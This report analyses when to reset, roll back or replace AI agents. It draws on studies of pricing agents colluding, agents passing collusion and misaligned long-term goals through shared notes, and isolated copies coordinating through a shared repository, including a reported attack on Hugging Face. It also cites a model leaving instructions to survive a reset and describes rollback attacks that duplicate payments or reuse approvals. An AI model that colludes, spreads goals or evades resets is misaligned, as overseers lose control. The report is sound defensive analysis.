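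Now suppose that one of the agents is replaced with probability *q* after each round, and that the newcomer knows nothing of the arrangement, so collusion ends. The arrangement reaches the next round only with probability 1 − *q*, and the condition becomes

δ(1 − *q*) ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*)

With a discount factor of 0.9, collusion lasts until *q* exceeds about 0.44, or a new agent every two and a quarter months on average. Replacing an agent once a year would have little effect. If undercutting earned €700 instead of €1,000, agents would have less to gain from it, and *q* would have to exceed 0.78 to end the collusion.

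Replacement is even less effective if the newcomer reads its predecessor's notes. Let *m* be the share of newcomers that learn of the arrangement this way and continue it. Collusion then ends with probability *q*(1 − *m*) per round. If *m* is above about 56 percent, even replacing an agent every month is not enough.

Collusion can last under this condition, but agents won't necessarily start it. They also have to settle on a price and notice when one of them departs from it.

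### Experiments with pricing agents

Economists first saw software collude in much simpler programs. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied programs that used Q-learning, which means they learned by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. After a price cut, they punished each other for a while and then gradually returned to cooperation.

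Language models don't need such long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents set prices for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximize long-run profit and never mentioned collusion. Each price came from a separate call to the model, which received the last 100 rounds of prices and the plans and insights written by the previous call. Each seller was therefore a persistent agent, although no call lasted longer than a round. With one version of the instructions, GPT-4 agents earned almost as much as a monopolist would. In a repeat with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

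Fish and colleagues also tested whether the notes affected prices. They went back to early rounds of finished runs, deleted an agent's insights and replaced its plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then raised their prices by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. The effect is small, but it shows that an agent's notes to its successor can change the price.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the repeated-game condition more directly. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied how far ahead the agents had to plan, what they knew about a rival's past prices, and the number of sellers.

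| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Patience mattered, as the theory predicts, and so did memory of the rival, since an agent that can't see past prices can't tell when to punish a price cut. But when Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, the average price was almost unchanged at 1.69. Those agents still had to maximize profit over many rounds, so their discount factor may have stayed above the threshold. The agents also wrote about price wars more often than before, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

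Collusion also depends on the model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put cheap models from four companies into markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79 percent of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini agents 72 percent, DeepSeek agents 24 percent and GPT agents none. Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average, although sellers colluded less in markets with one seller of each model. In an example from Lee, a seller earns 0.20 per round by colluding, 0.34 by undercutting the others once, and 0.08 in a competitive market. To meet the condition, this seller needs a discount factor of about 0.54, close to the one in the hauliers' case.

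High prices alone don't prove that agents are colluding. Lee cites research in which Q-learning programs ended up with high prices because they had not tried enough alternatives. But Lee also cites a study of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose only after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software. Collusion explains that pattern better than a simple failure to explore does.

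### Replacing one colluder or both

Unlike these experiments, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) replaced an agent partway through. It used a different setting, in which two agents check each other's programming work. An agent may accept the other's work only after reading the complete log of how it was done, but the messages are too short to hold the log. The agents earn points for correct verdicts, and accepting usually earns more than rejecting. Fresh agents follow the rule and reject, but after several rewarded rounds, many pairs start accepting anyway.

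For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs at the point where both agents had accepted for the second time. He then continued each history with one thing changed. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
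| Reward stops, earlier messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Collusion between language models can outlast the incentive that created it. Most pairs kept colluding after the reward ended, although the repeated-game model would predict that they stop once they have nothing to gain. They had apparently learned that a summary is good enough evidence, and that lesson stayed in their memory.

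Replacing one agent looks effective in the table only because the newcomer always refused unverified work once the reward had stopped. The agent that stayed still accepted it in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its verdicts. When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept it too. Within five rounds, collusion had formed again in 13 of 15 Gemini runs and 15 of 30 GPT-6 Luna runs, compared with 4 of 15 and 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different company's model.

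Wiping both memories removed the habit but not the cause, as DeepSeek's 79 percent in the last row shows. Making the rule possible to follow worked best. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, colluding pairs with their memories intact accepted planted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

This result comes from one game in which the agents kept full transcripts, and agents with short notes might stop colluding more easily. Cahyono also selected pairs that had colluded fairly quickly, and agents that stop following an impossible rule are hardly conspirators. A deployer can still use the result. If the furniture maker finds that its invoice agent and its checking agent have been approving each other's work without proper checks, it should clear both memories and find out what made checking so difficult.

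### Rotating people

Employers have long rotated staff to prevent the same problem. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* describes how customs services rotate officials between offices. The German federal government introduced a similar policy for sensitive posts in 1998, and Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999) tested the idea with students in a laboratory.

The students played 30 rounds as firms and public officials. A firm could offer a bribe of up to 9 tokens, and the experimenter tripled whatever the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision and one that favored the firm but cost the official a little and harmed everyone outside the pair. With each accepted bribe, both players had a 0.3 percent chance of losing all their earnings.

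A bribe of 6 tokens followed by a favor gave each player 48 tokens, compared with 36 if neither did anything corrupt. An official who kept the bribe and decided honestly got 54. In a repeated game, the official therefore gains from granting the favor if they value the next round more than (54 − 48)/(54 − 36), or one third, as much as the current one, so moderate concern for future bribes from the same firm is enough. An official who has a new partner every round doesn't have this incentive to grant the favor.

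In a bribery experiment, Abbink compared fixed pairs of players with pairs that changed at random each round. Changing the pairs reduced the average bribe from 2.93 to 1.65 tokens and the share of corrupt decisions from 43.3 to 14.3 percent. Some corruption remained because some people return a favor even to a stranger. The players couldn't recognize earlier partners, so their position differed from that of a new official who inherits a file on which firms pay well, or an agent that reads its predecessor's notes.

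Later experiments had broadly similar results, but differed on how firms react. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer bad decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned fewer favors to strangers, and German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes.

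In real fraud cases, tenure is linked to the size of the loss. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers.

| Time with the employer | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 10% | $50,000 |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 |
| Over 10 years | 21% | $200,000 |

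Tenure may not cause the larger losses. Long-serving staff often hold senior posts, and the median loss was $475,000 for frauds by owners and executives but $50,000 for those by ordinary employees. The survey also has no figures on honest staff, so it can't show whether people become more likely to commit fraud the longer they stay. Each examiner reported the largest case they had recently investigated, so typical frauds are probably smaller.

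Frauds with more perpetrators caused larger losses. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. In 29 percent of corruption cases, the perpetrator had been unusually close to a supplier or customer, compared with 17 percent of all cases. The median loss in cases with that warning sign was $300,000, according to ACFE.

But rotation has drawbacks. Abbink lists the time officials need to settle into each new post, the extra training, and the higher salaries of people who can do several jobs. The drawbacks could be especially large for auditors, because an auditor who is new to a company is least able to see what is odd about its accounts. Suppose a new auditor needs about 0.7 years to become fully productive, like the most experienced newcomers in the Danish survey. A company that changes auditors every five years would then have one who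 is still learning about 14 percent of the time. With a change every year, that rises to 70 percent.

With agents, rotation could require much less time for learning the job, since a successor can read everything its predecessor wrote. But those same notes can also pass on the collusion.

### Goals that spread through shared memory

Bad behavior can also spread between agents without any agreement between them. An agent may drift because of its own notes, and if other agents read those notes, they may drift too. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, Alex Mallen argues that some goals are especially likely to spread this way. He starts with an agent that behaves well almost all the time. In some unusual situation, one instance of that agent adopts a goal that its developer never intended.

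A goal that concerns only the current task disappears when the task ends. But an instance with a long-term goal has a reason to pass it on to later instances, since they can keep working on it. Mallen's example is an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does something trivial in response, but occasionally it leaves a note urging later instances to care about the issue. Some of them adopt the concern and write notes of their own. Long-term goals therefore tend to spread between instances, unlike short-term ones, and they are also the goals most likely to lead an AI to seek power.

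Whether such a goal spreads depends on how many instances read each note and what fraction of them adopt the goal. If 1,000 instances read each note and one in 500 adopts the goal and writes a similar note, each affected instance produces two more on average. If only one in 2,000 does, the goal dies out. A memory store that every agent in a company reads is therefore riskier than a private one, and a company can reduce the number of readers by giving each role its own store.

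One objection is that selection is weaker in deployment than in training. During training, software scores a vast number of outputs and adjusts the model after each batch, so even a slight advantage can build up. An agent's notes don't go through this process. Most of them are about things like surcharges and field names. A note about some distant goal doesn't help anyone pay an invoice, so there is no particular reason for it to be kept.

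This objection is convincing for goals that spread by accident. It is weaker for an instance that writes a note on purpose, because that takes one decision rather than a long process of selection. Mallen also thinks that spread is in some ways easier in deployment, because an AI that acquires a bad goal there had nothing to hide when the developer tested it, whereas one that acquires it in training has to hide it through most of the tests. But he calls the risk speculative, and he knew of no clear example when he first described it.

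He returned to the subject in 2026 in a review of what AI companies publish about the risks of their models. By then he had one partial example, a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. He attributes this to a character trait that spread through public posts. The trait was not a long-term goal, and people noticed it quickly.

According to Redwood Research's review, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed bad goals spreading during deployment. Google DeepMind's document on Gemini 3.1, xAI's on Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's on GPT-5.5 did not, although OpenAI's had more evidence on monitoring than the other two. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk of losing control of the model but also did not discuss this kind of spread.

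Mallen largely agrees with Anthropic's analysis, which relies on Mythos being too poor at long-term planning to spread a goal unnoticed. But he points out that the report's overall risk assessment never mentions the subject again, and he expects the argument to fail as models improve. A company might instead argue that this didn't happen with its earlier models. Mallen finds that somewhat reasonable if the new model resembles the earlier ones, but less so the more capable the new model is.

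He considers spread during deployment the most plausible way for an AI to become consistently hostile in the near future, though quite unlikely for the models of the time. Companies have since released stronger models. There is still little evidence, but a company that tests only a fresh copy of its model hasn't checked for this risk.

### Copies that coordinate without a shared past

Fresh instances can collude without memory because copies of one model have the same weights and tend to make the same choices. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave copies a quiz in which each had only some of the answers. The rules forbade sharing answers. The copies had no common history and couldn't talk directly, but they could all write in a shared space. The researchers counted how often a copy that lacked an answer used one that another copy had left there.

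Averaged over five models, collusion occurred in 17 percent of possible cases with 2 copies, 39 percent with 16 and 56 percent with 128. In small groups, the copies tended to think of the same place. In the largest groups, most models colluded more than this would explain, because copies also reacted to what others had already written. The common space served as a kind of memory, even though each copy started fresh.

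Tan and colleagues describe a similar case outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used a shared software repository to organize an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A deployer that relies on fresh instances therefore also has to control where they can write data.

In the quiz with 128 copies, the collusion rate ranged from 13 to 93 percent depending on the model, and more capable models did not necessarily collude more. In a separate comparison with 16 copies, Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded when the rule was in force but did so in 55 percent of cases without it. Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the average of the two single-model groups. Mixing probably helped here because the copies had to arrive at the same choice on their own. Lee's sellers could see each other's prices, so they had less need to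 think alike.

The same ability can be useful. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where players succeed by choosing the same answer without talking. The models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family did especially well. In a search and rescue operation with poor communications, drones and planning software might need this skill to settle on a meeting point.

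### Honest bargains also need a future

The repeated-game condition applies to honest cooperation as well as collusion. Suppose a timber supplier reserves its best oak for a furniture maker, which in return pays early. The supplier could earn more this month by sending worse timber, just as a colluding haulier could earn more by undercutting its partner. The supplier keeps its side of the bargain because it expects many more orders. If the furniture maker used a new agent for each order and kept no record, nobody would reward the supplier for good timber or complain about bad timber, and the bargain would collapse.

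But honest partners can also protect a bargain by writing it into a contract and going to court if someone breaks it. The supplier can also rely on the furniture maker's reputation, which belongs to the company and outlasts any one agent. Colluders can't go to court to enforce their deal, and they have good reason to keep it out of the official records. Replacing agents often should therefore harm secret deals more than honest ones, as long as the company records what its agents have promised.

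This advantage is smaller when agents collude through prices that everyone can see. If a haulier replaced its quoting agent, the new one could look up a year of quotes, notice that nobody undercuts anyone, and quote the same high price.

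## What resetting achieves and how often to do it

By October, the furniture maker's invoice agent has an expired surcharge and a forger's account number in its notes, and it has concluded that paying disputed invoices works well. The clerk knows about none of this, but if she returns the agent to its approved starting state, all of it disappears. The main attraction of a reset is that it removes problems nobody has found, whereas to edit a bad note or set up a monitor, somebody has to know roughly what is wrong.

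A reset also restores the version that the company tested in January, at least until the agent starts learning again.

Resets also limit how long a plan can run. If an agent needs six months to shift a company's business toward a favored supplier, a monthly reset would interrupt the plan. But the agent may leave instructions somewhere the reset doesn't erase, as Claude tried to do in the safety test that Hadfield and Koh cite.

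### Restarting software before it fails

Engineers were restarting healthy programs on purpose long before AI agents existed. Programs that run for a long time often accumulate small problems, such as memory they reserve and never release, until they slow down or crash. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) describes stopping a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it from a clean internal state, preferably when it is least busy. Huang and colleagues used this method at the telephone company AT&T, including in a system that collected billing data.

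Restarting a program clears the conditions that a fault has built up but leaves the fault in the code, as Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi explain in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*. This is still worthwhile because operators often can't fix the fault, for example because they don't have the source code. A deployer is in a similar position with a model whose weights it can't change. The paper's most serious example is the Patriot missile system, in which accumulated errors led to a failure that killed people.

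Apps on phones take longer to open the longer the system has been running. *A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors* (2020) reports that clearing certain system components reduced this slowdown by 46 percent on average. Phones also ran 87 percent longer before an app took 200 milliseconds more to open than at the start.

These figures don't apply to agents. A phone loses little of value when its memory is cleared, but an agent loses everything it has learned. Users also notice when a phone slows down, whereas nobody may notice that an agent has stored a false account number.

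### Why a steady failure rate matters

Engineers who maintain machines have a standard way to decide when to replace a part that still works. Let *S*(*T*) be the probability that the part survives to age *T*, *c*ₚ the cost of a planned replacement and *c*_f the cost of replacing it after a failure. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) gives the long-run cost per unit of time as

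cost rate = [*c*ₚ × *S*(*T*) + *c*_f × (1 − *S*(*T*))] / average time until replacement

The best *T* minimizes this rate. But Fox (1965), in *An Adaptive Age Replacement Policy*, points out that planned replacement makes sense only if a failure costs more than a planned replacement and the failure rate rises with age. Suppose a pump has a 1 percent chance of failing each week, however old it is. A new pump would have the same chance, so replacing a working one gains nothing. *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate* proves that the best time for a planned replacement can't be at an age when the failure rate is falling.

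Dohi and colleagues reached a similar result for software. If a program fails at a constant rate once it has become liable to fail, the operator should restart it as soon as it enters that state or not at all.

This is an argument against resetting agents only if everyone can see a failure, as the theory assumes. Someone replaces the pump when it stops, but an agent keeps working after a false account number enters its notes, and the number stays there. A forged letter is about as likely to arrive in the tenth month as in the first, yet unnoticed faults that arrive at a constant rate build up. The expected harm per task therefore grows with the agent's age, even though nothing wears out.

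A reset helps only with harm that persists in the instance. If a model misreads one invoice in 200 at random and this leaves no trace in its notes, a new copy will make the same mistake just as often.

### How long to wait between resets

A deployer can treat the time from one reset to the next as a cycle of *T* tasks. Let *g*(*t*) be what the agent's experience adds on task *t*, compared with a fresh instance, and *h*(*t*) the extra harm to expect on that task. The restart cost *R* includes checking the starting state and handing over unfinished business. The average net value per task is

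*A*(*T*) = [Σ (*g*(*t*) − *h*(*t*)) − *R*] / *T*, summed over tasks 1 to *T*

One more task adds *g* − *h* to the total. If this is more than the average so far, it raises the average, and if it is less, it lowers it. The best cycle therefore ends when the current net gain has fallen to the average:

*g*(*T*) − *h*(*T*) = *A*(*T*)

If expected harm stays the same at every age while the agent keeps learning or levels off, the current net gain never falls to the average, because the average includes the restart cost and the early tasks when the agent knew little. The deployer should then never reset. Resetting is worthwhile only if the net gain eventually falls, usually because harm has grown. For agents whose performance peaks and then declines, as in the puzzle experiments by Zhang and colleagues, *g* also falls, which is another reason to reset.

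### An invented example

Suppose that, in euros per task,

*g*(*t*) = 10(1 − e^(−*t*/20))

*h*(*t*) = 8(1 − e^(−*t*/200))

and that each restart costs €50. These numbers are invented. The agent learns quickly, reaching 63 percent of its full gain of €10 after 20 tasks and over 99 percent after 100. The harm curve describes a lasting fault that has a 1 in 200 chance of entering on each task and then costs €8 per task until the next reset. After 140 tasks, the chance that it has entered is about 50 percent.

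| Tasks between resets | Learning gain per task | Expected harm per task | Restart cost per task | Net value per task | Net value to a deployer that bears a quarter of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | €3.7 | €0.4 | €2.5 | €0.8 | €1.1 |
| 50 | €6.3 | €0.9 | €1.0 | €4.4 | €5.1 |
| 100 | €8.0 | €1.7 | €0.5 | €5.8 | €7.1 |
| 140 | €8.6 | €2.2 | €0.4 | €6.0 | €7.7 |
| 200 | €9.0 | €2.9 | €0.3 | €5.8 | €8.0 |
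| 425 | €9.5 | €4.7 | €0.1 | €4.7 | €8.2 |
| No reset, long run | €10.0 | €8.0 | €0.0 | €2.0 | €8.0 |

It is best to reset the agent about every 140 tasks. At that point it produces €10 of value and €4 of expected harm per task, so its net value is €6 per task, the same as its average over the whole cycle. Without resets, the net value falls to €2 per task.

The exact interval matters little as long as it isn't too short. Resetting every 100 or every 200 tasks gives up less than 3 percent of the best achievable value. Resetting every 50 gives up about a quarter, because the agent spends most of its time relearning. Relearning after each reset costs about €200, four times the cost of the restart itself.

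This tolerance helps because a deployer can't measure *h* well. It can estimate *g* by comparing its agent with a fresh copy, but *h* depends on faults nobody has found. If lasting faults occurred twice as often, the best cycle would shorten only from 140 tasks to about 110, and a deployer that kept the 140-task cycle would lose less than 2 percent.

For cycles short enough that harm still grows in a nearly straight line, a rule of thumb is

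*T* ≈ √(2(*R* + *L*)/*k*)

where *L* is the value lost to relearning and *k* is the growth in expected harm from one task to the next. Because of the square root, a fault that is a hundred times rarer makes the cycle only about ten times longer. With a 1 in 20,000 chance per task, the best interval would be roughly 1,100 tasks, or four weeks at forty invoices a day.

### Who bears the harm and who finds the fault

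If other people bear three-quarters of the harm in the example, the deployer does best by resetting about every 425 tasks. This raises its own value from €7.7 to €8.2 per task but lowers the total value, which also counts the harm to others, from €6.0 to €4.7. A deployer that bears less than about 16 percent of the harm would never reset, because the harm it avoided would be less than the cost of relearning and restarting. A regulator or insurer concerned about outsiders might therefore set a maximum interval between resets, though the agent would then lose some learning.

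Monitoring can also make planned resets unnecessary. Suppose the clerk finds each lasting fault after an average of 50 tasks and removes it at no cost, without touching the agent's other notes. The long-run harm falls from €8 to €1.60 per task, and planned resets are no longer worthwhile. In this example, they are worthwhile only if faults last more than about 130 tasks on average.

Resets are therefore best suited to faults that stay hidden for a long time. A company that checks every payment against the ledger each evening has little need to reset an agent to deal with errors the check would catch. It may still need resets to deal with a habit such as paying disputed invoices too readily, which the check would miss because each payment matches a real invoice.

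### Where lessons survive a reset

The example assumes that each reset removes everything, but a deployer may clear the agent's notes and miss other places where its lessons survive. The invoice agent may have written a script that rounds foreign currency wrongly and saved it in a folder that other agents use. The checking agent may have copied the rule that hauliers can bill 2 percent over the order. If the invoice agent emailed that rule to a new haulier, the haulier will expect the company to honor it.

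Agents write memories from other memories, so there are many copies. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which a memory system generated 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting the original message leaves these copies in place, and the message's text may also remain in backups and unused parts of a database. Mem0 version 2.2.1 even writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

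*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) traces what an agent derived from each source, including summaries, saved outputs and skills. When a source turns out to be wrong, the system first withdraws everything derived from it, then returns only repaired items that pass a check. Withdrawing everything first keeps the agent from acting on a bad summary during the repair. But the system needs a record of what each item was derived from, and Ding and colleagues point out that a careless summary destroys this record.

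Few researchers have worked on removing or reversing what an agent has stored. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting and 27 with any form of rollback. Much of the work on forgetting only lowers the priority of old entries, which remain retrievable with the right query. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery succeeds after stored state has gone wrong, or what resources recovery takes.

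An incomplete reset can be worse than none, since the agent loses its useful lessons while the fault survives. In the invented example, suppose each reset misses the lasting fault half the time because the fault is in a shared file. Resetting every 140 tasks would then be worth about €4.0 per task instead of €6.0. If resets always missed the fault, it would eventually become permanent and the value would fall to €0.2 per task, compared with €2 for an agent that is never reset.

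A reset can't remove a fault in the model's weights, because the weights are part of the approved starting state. Removing the fault requires a different model or a change to the weights. One way to change them is *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, but it is still unreliable. Ding and colleagues cite research showing that the result depends on the order of the model's training stages, and other research showing that a dishonest provider can keep the data and still pass a check meant to confirm its removal.

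### Rolling back instead of starting over

A *rollback* returns the agent to an earlier saved state, so it loses only what happened since. In *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, Garg, Huang and colleagues call rollback corrective, because it follows a failure, and rejuvenation preventive. The furniture maker could use both by resetting its agent every quarter and rolling it back whenever somebody finds a serious fault.

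The saved state has to be older than the fault. If the forged letter arrived in May and the company discovers the fraud in July, a copy from June still contains the forger's account number. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats restoring a state and judging whether it is still fit to use as separate steps. If nobody knows when the fault entered, the company has to go back further than necessary, and the rollback becomes more like a full reset.

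The saved copy also has to include the memory store. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a design that saves the store together with the agent's working environment, so that corrupted memories don't survive a rollback. After an attack, the system also reduces the agent's privileges and restores them gradually after several safe actions in a row, for example five.

Many existing tools save much less. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 347 tasks each, mostly in a computer terminal. It ran each task to the end, then restored a randomly chosen saved state and let the agent continue. LangGraph and CrewAI mainly save the agent's conversation and progress. Hermes and Cline save its project files and varying amounts of the conversation. E2B saves the whole isolated computer the agent runs on. The table shows the share of tasks in which each problem occurred.

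| Problem after the rollback | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The saved copy lacked something the agent needed | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% |
| Parts of the saved copy came from different moments | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% |
| Something outside had changed since the save | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% |
| The agent produced a different result the second time | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% |
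| The agent forgot an action whose effects remained | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |

Wu and colleagues counted only problems involving something that could change the task's outcome, but many of these would do no harm in practice. The tools also save at different moments, so the table isn't a ranking. It does suggest that saving the whole machine prevents gaps and contradictions inside the agent's environment, though no tool can restore the world outside it.

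The last row would probably look much worse for an invoice agent, because almost every payment has lasting effects outside the test environment, while few of the test tasks did. In another test, with 96 payments, messages and other lasting actions, Wu and colleagues interrupted the agent between acting and recording the action. When the agent acted first, recovery failed in 90 cases, usually because the agent could act twice. When it recorded the action first, recovery failed in 93, because the agent could skip an action it had never taken. Changing the order evidently doesn't help, so the payment system has to keep its own record and refuse duplicates.

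### When rollback becomes a way to attack

An outsider can cause such failures on purpose. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that transfers money through a simulated bank. The bank rejects a second transfer with the same reference number. After the transfer, a receipt service controlled by the payee sends a faulty reply that crashes the agent, and the software restores the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent then writes a new reference number, so the bank accepts the transfer again. The duplicate transfer occurred in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

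Rollback can also revive a permission that somebody has already used. In another scenario, a dishonest employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, he rewinds the agent to the moment it received the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts to reuse the approval succeeded when the server checked only that it was genuine, and all failed when the server kept a list of used approvals. An auditor would find a real approval in the records, but it would be for the wrong customer.

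Wu and colleagues built a similar attack on a check for malicious code. An agent cleans a repository, scans it and records that it is safe. The attacker then causes an error that leads the user to restore the uncleaned files. The agent still remembers the successful scan, so it releases the malicious version. Wu and colleagues also tried to turn 30 of the problems from their tests into attacks, and all 30 worked.

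The most reliable defenses are outside the agent. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied a common fault in which a server carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. Without the fault, the agents completed 83.5 percent of runs. When the fault was added to those same runs, they recovered only 46.7 percent of the time. If they simply tried again, they duplicated an action in 53.3 percent of trials.

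Sah and colleagues then attached a key to each request so that a server could recognize a repeat. Recovery rose from 40 to 100 percent for subscription renewals and from 65 to 100 percent for wire transfers, because the payment servers supported the keys. Most servers in the test did not support them, and on those servers the keys made no difference unless something else blocked duplicates. The main study used small open models, but commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

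Before scheduling resets or allowing rollbacks, the furniture maker should therefore make sure its payment system recognizes repeated payments and keeps a list of used approvals. The software, not the model, should create the reference numbers. A full reset avoids the danger of half-remembered approvals, but the new instance still has to check the ledger before it pays anything. A useful precaution in *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, is to let the agent act only after software has checked that the restored data match the saved copy.

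### What a reset loses

The largest loss is usually the agent's experience, which appears in the model as relearning. The timing of the reset affects how much else is lost. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), coding agents lost part of their history partway through a task. When one agent lost all its tool output, it solved nothing. When it also lost its own reasoning, it listed the same folder over and over until the software stopped it. A deployer should therefore wait to reset the agent until it has finished its current task, and hand over any open commitments in writing.

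Partial deletion can also confuse an agent. Some agents in the same study mistook leftover fragments of text for file damage and tried to repair it. This seemed to happen less when a notice marked what was missing, though the study presents that as an interpretation, not an established cause.

An agent that has forgotten its mistakes is likely to repeat them. The invoice agent would ask the clerk about the surcharge again, which is only a nuisance. But if the forger resent the letter, the agent could accept it again, because the reset removed the false account number but not the weakness that led the agent to accept it. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a rollback system that lets the agent keep information from its previous attempts. This should help with mistakes the agent has recognized, but the agent could also keep a wrong conclusion.

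Frequent resets also make it harder to learn how long an agent can safely run. Fox observed that we learn how long a part lasts only when it fails, because a planned replacement shows only that it would have lasted longer. A company that resets every week never sees how its agent behaves after two months. It could find out by letting one copy run longer with simulated payments and comparing its decisions with those of newer copies.

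If the deployer wipes the logs along with the memory, it may never find out what went wrong. The clerk could reset the agent in October and stop the overpayments without learning about them, so the company would never ask for its money back. Before resetting anything, the deployer should copy the notes and logs to a place the agent can't read.

Keeping the old notes conflicts with a customer's request to delete personal information. Ding and colleagues note that a log nobody can alter is ideal for an auditor but makes real deletion impossible. Similarly, Mem0's history table could help the clerk trace a bad note, but it also preserves an address that a customer asked the company to forget. The furniture maker could keep payment records for as long as the law requires and delete the other old notes after a fixed period. That period should be long enough to cover errors like the surcharge that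 took seven months to surface.

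## Keeping the knowledge while replacing the instance

A company can discard an AI agent after every invoice and still keep its notes word for word, whereas a company that replaces an experienced clerk loses whatever she hasn't written down or taught to someone else. If someone checks the agent's notes before other instances use them, the company can learn from experience without relying on an agent that has run for months.

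A company can keep knowledge in four steps while each instance still counts as fresh. A short-lived instance proposes a lesson, the lesson passes or fails a check, the company stores the approved version, and later instances can read that version but can't change it.

### From an invoice to an approved note

Suppose an instance learns in March that the haulier may add a fuel surcharge. Before it ends, it writes a note, with a link to the clerk's message, in a folder of proposals that no other instance reads. This stops an unchecked claim from affecting the next payment. If a forged letter gave a new bank account, the false details would stay in this folder too.

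The company loses any lesson that the instance fails to propose. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post by the LessWrong contributor HunterJay, explains why this step is hard for models. To write a useful note, a model has to distinguish what it learned on the job from what it learned in training. It also has to guess how a fresh instance will react to the note.

A deployer can recover some missed lessons by keeping the transcripts and searching them later. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job in which a model reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The job takes minutes to hours and never changes the original, so people can compare the two stores and discard the new one. The furniture maker's forty invoices a day, at one session each, would reach the 100-session limit in two and a half days, so it would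 have to run the job about twice a week or choose which sessions to include. A deployer can also skip review and let the job update memory automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

If each job starts from the last one's output, small distortions can build up, as they did in the puzzle experiments by Zhang and colleagues. They also found that when GPT-5.4 built a good store and a weaker, much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, took over updating it, the store became less useful to all three models that read it. A deployer that wants to save money should therefore use the cheap model only to read notes.

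The clerk then checks the proposed note against the haulier's contract and adds the missing end date. If the proposal is a rule about how to act, software can run test cases with and without it. These checks delay the use of new lessons. If the clerk reviews proposals at the end of every Friday, a lesson waits two and a half working days on average. If the lesson concerns two invoices a day, instances handle about five invoices without it. A strict reviewer also rejects some good lessons.

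The company then stores the approved version so that it can trace and undo mistakes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes pairing an editable store with a log that nobody can alter, and treating the log as the source of truth. The design also filters what an instance can read, based on who is asking and how current the entry is. In October, this filter could hide the expired surcharge. Somebody still has to keep the notes up to date, and people may trust an old note too much because a colleague once approved it.

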